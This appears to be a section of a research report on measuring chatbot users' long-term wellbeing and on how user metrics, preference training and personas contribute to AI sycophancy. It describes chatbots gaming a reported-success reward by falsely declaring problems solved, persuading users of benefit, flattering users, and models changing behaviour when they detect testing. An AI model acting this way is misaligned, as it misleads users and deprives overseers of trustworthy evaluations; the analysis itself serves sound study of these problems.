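### Predicting a slow outcome from early measurements

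Economists have another answer to the problem of delay. A surrogate index uses data on past users to predict a long-term outcome from short-term measurements. After a one-week A/B test, the company compares the predictions for the two groups instead of waiting for the outcome itself:

estimated long-term effect = average prediction for the test group - average prediction for the control group

Suppose a company has surveyed past users about their wellbeing after six months, on a scale from 0 to 100. It finds that two measurements from their first week predict the answers:

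predicted wellbeing = 60 + 10 × S - 2 × N

S is the share of sessions after which the user reported getting what they came for, and N is the number of nights that week with a chat after midnight. In the control group, S is 0.6 and N is 1, which gives a prediction of 64. A new version raises S to 0.7 and N to 1.2, which gives a prediction of 64.6. The estimated effect is therefore a gain of 0.6 points, and the estimate is available after one week instead of six months.

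*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind such an estimate:

- Nothing besides the new version makes the test and control groups differ systematically. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The new version affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements.
- Early measurements predict the outcome for the new version's users as they did for past users.

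Random assignment in the A/B test doesn't guarantee the last two, and it doesn't remove confounding from the historical data. People with secure jobs may report more success in their first week and also feel better six months later, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The coefficient of 10 would then be too high. If the real effect of S were 4 instead, the new version's gain of 0.4 points from better answers would cancel its loss of 0.4 from late nights. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that confounding of this kind can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement and lowers long-term retention.

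The method has a reasonable record in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares a surrogate index with companies' usual shortcut of optimizing early results. After the first month, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy optimized directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examines 200 A/B tests at Netflix and concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighs the loss of reliability.

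Companies log revenue automatically, but they can learn about wellbeing only by asking people, and those who are doing worst may not reply. Without surveys, a company will probably choose a long-term outcome that it already records. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry practice, describes a simple method called an "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. A chatbot company could use one to forecast return visits, but this would not measure wellbeing.

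### When the early measurements become the target

The prediction becomes less accurate if the company starts training the chatbot to improve the early measurements. In the example, reported success predicted wellbeing because past users who reported success had usually solved their problem. Suppose the company rewards the chatbot for reported success, and the chatbot learns to end conversations by confidently declaring the problem solved. More users then report success, even though slightly fewer have solved their problem.

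| Version | Reported success | Problems really solved | Late nights | Predicted wellbeing | Actual wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Better answers | 70% | 70% | 1.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Trained on reported success | 90% | 55% | 1.0 | 67.0 | 63.5 |

The worst version has the highest prediction because reported success no longer relates to long-term wellbeing as it did in the historical data. Meta's heart predictor similarly overestimated the versions trained to score highly on it. Adding more early measurements would help only if the chatbot couldn't influence them as easily.

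Choosing releases by the index creates a milder version of this problem, because the chosen release's score will tend to be too high. To limit the damage, the company could keep the index out of the training reward, survey some users of each released version months later, and use their answers to refit the formula. The refitted formula would still be based on an earlier model, so the surveys would have to continue for as long as the company used the index.

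A delayed survey can be gamed too. A chatbot rewarded for good survey answers might learn to persuade people that it has improved their lives, and a dependent user may sincerely agree. Running the survey outside the chatbot and asking about specific things, such as time spent with friends, would make this harder.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have shown that a company can measure users' wellbeing over time, but that the results are hard to interpret. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined product data with a randomized trial, focusing on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud.

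The product study compared heavy users of this mode with randomly selected users. Heavy users had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. In November 2024, 4,076 people answered a short survey, 1,743 of them heavy users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views.

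The survey was an optional pop-up on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices, so the respondents may not represent voice users well. Automated classifiers also scanned over 3 million conversations for emotional content. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of that content.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

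The trial produced two kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse:

| Comparison | Did the researchers assign it at random? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and text versions | Yes | Voice went with better wellbeing after adjustment for time spent |
| Heavier and lighter use | No | Heavier use went with more dependence and less contact with people |

People chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the link with heavy use doesn't show that using it less would have helped them. A trial could test that by randomly assigning some participants a daily limit.

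Phang and colleagues also adjusted the finding about voice for how long people used the chatbot, so it is not a pure randomized effect. If voice made people talk longer and longer use harmed them, this adjustment would remove some of the harm that voice caused from the estimate. To estimate the full effect of offering voice, an analyst would compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however much they used the chatbot. The researchers call the effect of voice "highly nuanced" and report that it depended on people's initial emotional state and total use. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

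### What the trial implies for a wellbeing metric

With about 490 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.18 standard deviations. In Kirk and colleagues' larger trial, any effect of warmth on emotional health was probably below 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a company would need survey answers from about 6,300 people in each group. If 5% of users replied, it would have to invite around 125,000 people per group, which is feasible for ChatGPT but not for a small competitor.

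The same data would make a poor training reward. Participants in the trial had an average of 32 conversations. If someone was less lonely at the end of the month, no one could tell from the score which conversation had helped, or whether the reason was a new job or friend. In an A/B test, averaging over thousands of people cancels much of this noise. But reinforcement learning would need a model that predicts wellbeing from single conversations, and the chatbot could learn to exploit that model's errors.

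Surveys like these also require a company to connect what people said in private with how they are doing. In the product study, the team linked survey answers to internal user identifiers. To protect privacy, it classified the conversations automatically, without any human reading them, and stored only the category labels. This safeguard is reasonable, but a record that someone shows signs of loneliness or dependence is sensitive even without the text. A company could reduce the risk by asking for consent, deleting individual records once it has the group averages, and keeping the data away from advertising and personalization.

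### OpenAI's tests for reliance and distress

In an August 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", not just whether users liked an answer. It also described working with more than 90 physicians on rubrics for multi-turn conversations. The statement sets no numerical target for usefulness or wellbeing.

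OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives more detail about its expert rubrics, which the company calls taxonomies. The one for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from signs of an exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated models' responses, and OpenAI used the taxonomies both to teach its models and to test them. These are its results for an updated version of GPT-5:

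| Subject | Weekly users with possible signs | Answers that met the rubric, before → after | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

About 1.2 million people make up 0.15% of 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that such rare signs are hard to detect and that its estimates may change considerably. The scores in the middle column come from deliberately difficult conversations.

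The automated scores suggest that undesired answers about reliance fell from 50% to 3%, while the clinicians' ratings show a smaller improvement of 42%. These figures don't contradict each other, because the first is relative to the previous GPT-5 and the second to GPT-4o. The clinicians' ratings are still a useful check, since the automated grader uses the same rubric as the training. Clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Chance agreement would be 50% if half the answers were desirable, so expertise helps, but clinicians still often disagree.

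These tests also cover only the model's reply, not what the user does afterward. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it wants to add to the good things people provide, not replace them. Clinicians can judge whether that is a good reply, but they can't tell from it whether the user then called a friend. OpenAI could find out by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of the model and, a month later, asking those who consent the trial's questions about social contact.

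OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. It could now make reliance a launch condition, but only by deciding in advance what score would stop a launch, and the announcement gives no such score. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worse result on self-harm.

### Wellbeing and the risk of paternalism

A company that trains for wellbeing has to decide what counts as being better off. A user may want to spend the evening in a fantasy story and have no regrets later, and a chatbot that keeps suggesting a walk would be annoying and presumptuous. Hindsight ratings and surveys leave more of this judgment to users than expert rubrics do, though the company still chooses the questions and when to ask them.

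OpenAI's Model Spec has gradually covered this in more detail. The "No other objectives" section of the *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, but its list of examples doesn't include time spent. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes that section as OpenAI's commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" allows for long conversations that people value. But the company can't tell whether it is keeping the commitment unless it can separate beneficial time from the rest.

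The October 2026 version addresses the conflict between approval and paternalism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" but also warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants. The model should therefore consider how users might respond to information they have overlooked, raise it where appropriate, and leave the decision to them. In the café example, the model should tell the owner about the wages and still help with the menu if she decides to go ahead.

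This is close to the reflective judgment in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and it answers the simplest kind of paternalism well. It is harder to apply to someone who opens the app forty times a day and wishes he didn't, because each visit is also a decision. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the document's new examples for having obvious answers, which gives the model little guidance in difficult cases.

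Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also tells the model not to adopt a view merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the five values as a basis for good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the document and is testing new training methods to teach the values.

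Other developers publish similar documents. Microsoft released its own rulebook in September 2026, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz says emphasizes character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules. These documents can guide expert rubrics, but they can't replace measuring what happens to users.

### Whether any company rewards wellbeing

Meta, Chai Research, OpenAI and xAI have all described some of the rewards they use in training, but none has described a reward that measures how users fared after the conversation. OpenAI comes closest, with its reward for avoiding sycophancy and its use of clinicians' rubrics to teach models, but both assess the model's answers rather than users' later wellbeing. Companies disclose only part of their training, so it is unknown whether any of them uses a wellbeing reward.

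Cost and delay are enough to explain why such a reward would be rare, and companies may also fear losing users. OpenAI argues that its interests coincide with its users', because people who get real help will want more of it and keep their subscriptions. That may be true of someone who needs help with lab results every few months, but it is less likely for someone who would be better off using the chatbot half as much.

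A company could measure the conflict between wellbeing and retention by running a six-month holdout that records both. If the version that left people better off also retained more of them, the company would have a commercial reason to use it. If it retained fewer, the company would know how much retention it would lose for each point of wellbeing gained, and would have to decide whether to accept the loss.

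## How much chatbot flattery these channels explain

A chatbot can learn to flatter people even if its developer never trains it on user ratings. OLMo 3 is an open language model with published training data. Other language models wrote the answers in its preference pairs, and no product's users rated them. Yet Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that after preference training, the 7-billion-parameter version gave up 32% of its correct answers when a user objected.

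Sycophancy can arise without user metrics, so the question is how much they add to it. The other possible sources are pre-training text, paid annotators' preferences, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, a deliberately warm persona, and how users phrase their questions.

### What the early studies found

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had models read a user's biography and opinions, then choose between two sides of a related question. Large models tended to pick the user's side. But as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out, pretrained models already did this, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed it. OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when a writer known as nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on them in 2023,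 so it was also in dispute whether models are sycophantic before that training.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which answer annotators picked. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

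They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

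Sharma, Tong and colleagues concluded that human preferences were one of several causes of chatbot flattery. Their study used preferences from paid workers, so it offers only indirect evidence about ratings from a product's users.

### Comparing models at each training stage

More recent studies measure sycophancy in open models at every stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three model families. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the datasets most closely linked to sycophancy were fine-tuning sets, many of them about personas.

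The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training, because a model that ignored the user would still agree half the time on the opinion test. Tülu 3 agreed 84.8% of the time after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. Counting only agreement above 50%, the fine-tuned model had 83% as much as the preference-trained model. The argument that annotators are not to blame also has a gap. Frontier models that had been trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers, so those preferences may have reached the open models through the examples.

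*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints. Most lineages already gave way to users before post-training, which then raised or lowered the average rate. But post-training largely determined which questions a model gave way on. In predicting this pattern for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using its checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a different model trained from the same base removed 19%. An engagement or approval metric could therefore change which questions a chatbot flatters people on without changing how often it does so on average.

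Blank and colleagues' results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues'. Blank and colleagues found that preference training raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate from 12% to 32%, whereas Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%, when users disputed its answers. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. Blank and colleagues' simulated users merely objected, while Yang and colleagues' gave four increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations, so the fine-tuned model was already giving way most of the time before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* similarly finds that base models already follow a claim in the prompt, but that giving up an answer because someone objects mostly arises in post-training.

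### Preference data that looks harmless

Blank and colleagues also isolated a cause of sycophancy. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a small one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels to prefer the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same texts, so the direction of the preference caused the difference.

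A search of the full preference set found only 11 examples, or 0.004%, of a user disputing an answer, and none of them contained sycophantic agreement. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that filtering out 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

If users prefer a sycophantic model's answers for some other reason, such as clearer writing, training on their votes might pass on the sycophancy too. Nobody has shown this with real users' votes, but a company that read its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and found no flattery could not conclude that the data were harmless.

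### Personas, AI judges and the user's wording

A company may also make a chatbot flattering by trying to make it kind. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them substantially more sycophantic. This can happen without any user metric, although a company may have chosen the warm persona because users liked it.

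AI judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model using 20 such rubrics and using 20 that rewarded the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. They had picked values likely to show an effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results, so the experiment shows how rubrics can increase inappropriate agreement but not how large the effect usually is.

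The user's wording can have a much larger effect. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices, such as naming a cat Luna. Adding "I've settled on Luna" to a neutral question raised agreement by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the models. A rise in flattery in a company's logs could therefore come from users phrasing their questions differently, with no change to the model.

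### From metrics to flattery, premise by premise

User metrics make a chatbot more sycophantic only if users reward flattery, the metrics record this, the company uses them to train or select models, and the other training rewards don't cancel out the effect.

The first premise has good but limited support. In experiments, people rated agreeable chatbots above frank ones, though not above a default that was already agreeable. Users' votes on Arena also favored agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 12,759 Arena comparisons in which the user had made a claim. The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of them and less agreeable in 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 points. When the user's claim was a mistaken moral one, the margin was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, it was -2.3 points.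 The analysis doesn't adjust for answer length or style, which may partly explain why agreeable answers won.

Votes and thumbs ratings directly record the reward for flattery. The evidence that engagement metrics also record it is thinner. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, conversation length hardly differed between frank and sycophantic versions of the chatbot. The main evidence that people return more often to a flattering chatbot is what OpenAI employees said about one version of GPT-4o.

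The other two premises vary by product:

| Product | Did users reward flattery? | Did the metric affect training or selection? | Did the effect survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes, in experiments with GPT-4o and, by employees' accounts, in the A/B test | Yes, both | Yes, but OpenAI published no size |
| Meta AI, heart experiment | They rewarded warmth; nobody measured sycophancy | Yes, training | The warmth did |
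| Meta's AI characters | Thumbs-ups cluster where flattery is common | Yes, both | Unknown |
| Grok 4.1 | It won a live vote, but xAI gave no breakdown | Unclear | Sycophancy rose despite training against it |
| Claude | Conversations flagged as risky had above-average ratings | Anthropic's terms allow it | Unknown |
| Models on Arena | Yes, by the margins above | Developers can train on votes and test variants | Unknown |

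The evidence supports all four premises only for the April 2025 version of ChatGPT. The last premise fails most easily. Sycophancy dropped with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic, and this suggests that post-training can remove much of a product's flattery, whatever caused it.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

A randomized comparison of reward weights gives the best evidence of what causes flattery, because nothing else differs between the models. Meta's test of the heart reward is the only public example that involved a product's users. Its weakness is that Meta counted hearts and goodbyes but not how often the models agreed with users' mistakes.

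OpenAI's post-mortem is the next strongest evidence. The company could inspect its own training runs and logs, and what it said about its own role is more credible because it was admitting fault. But it had made several changes at once, and its diagnosis was only a judgment about them.

Employee testimony can reveal what a company leaves out, as it did with the finding that users returned more often to the HH version. Several people gave consistent accounts, but they didn't say how large the effects were, and they could not have known how a model trained without the thumbs reward would have behaved.

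Outside audits often measure behaviour more carefully than either of these. They rank lower here because an audit of a finished model can't show how it came to behave that way.

Inference from incentives is the weakest evidence. Every chatbot company benefits when users return, so the incentive can't explain why some products flatter more than others. Incentives also predict behavior poorly, as Chai's relatively low rate of manipulative goodbyes showed.

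### Why differences between companies don't reveal the channel

Parikh provides one of the broadest recent comparisons. The figures are the percentage-point changes in agreement when the user asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of "Is Luna the better choice?"

| Developer | Older model | Change | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4 | GPT-6.1 Sol | -28 |
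| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | +7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | -39 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | -9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | +5 | Grok 4.7 | -3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 72B | +16 | Qwen 3.8 2.4T | -5 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0 | V4 Pro | +4 |

Most of the older models' figures are too small to distinguish from zero. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models clearly resist the leading question, but that doesn't mean they are frank in general. One GPT-5.6 model agreed 28 points less when the user added "right?" but 48 points more when the user had "settled on" the choice.

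Other tests give different rankings. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. The four tests in syco-bench were only weakly related to one another.

Models from one company can also differ as much as models from rivals. In its first audit with Petri, its automated testing tool, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 3 a sycophancy score of about 0.037, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of about 0.007. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, which reduces the risk that the tool favours Anthropic's own models. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values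 depend on the choice of scenarios.

Sycophancy rates in real use also vary by topic. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Two companies with identical models would therefore report different rates if their users asked about different topics.

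Even a perfect test would measure only the net result of training. Suppose one company's thumbs reward adds 15 points of flattery and its corrective training removes 12, while a second company ignores ratings but its example answers add 5 points. The second chatbot flatters more, by 5 points to 3, although only the first company's metrics encourage flattery. Parikh's results suggest that such corrections may be common, since none of the four open training pipelines in the study produced the newer models' resistance to "right?".

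### Experiments and disclosures that would

No experiment can attribute a fixed percentage of all flattery to user metrics, because their effect depends on the other causes. In the earlier café example, a user reward with a weight of 2 adds about 70 percentage points of flattery if the model starts at 30%, but only about 7 if better example answers have lowered that to 1%. A company can still measure the effect for a particular model.

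The most direct way to measure how much a signal contributes to flattery is to remove it and retrain, as OpenAI could do for the April 2025 update. Training all eight combinations of the thumbs reward, memory and fresher data would also show how these changes interact. It would be better to train each combination several times, since results vary by chance between runs. OpenAI should then use more than one kind of sycophancy test, because two tests gave very different results for OLMo 3's preference training.

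A company could examine the reward itself with much less compute than retraining requires. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score pairs of agreeing and corrective answers. An auditor could do the same with a company's private reward, once with the thumbs component and once without it. If including that component raised the scores of agreeing answers relative to corrective ones, the thumbs data would be encouraging sycophancy. The test would not show how much sycophancy the model had learned in training as a result.

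Measuring the effect of the selection route would require companies to publish launch metrics for the losing candidates as well as the winner. If OpenAI had released the return rate and sycophancy score of every finalist in April 2025, outsiders could see whether the more flattering ones had higher return rates. A handful of finalists is too few to estimate a general relationship, so figures from many launches would be most useful.

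Auditors would also need the checkpoints from before and after each training stage, with the same system prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI have already tested each other's models for sycophancy and other problems, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes. Because those models were public, the companies could compare their behaviour but not trace its source.

Access alone won't make the results reliable, because many capable models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. In Anthropic's work on Petri, more realistic scenarios reduced the signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, so about half remained.
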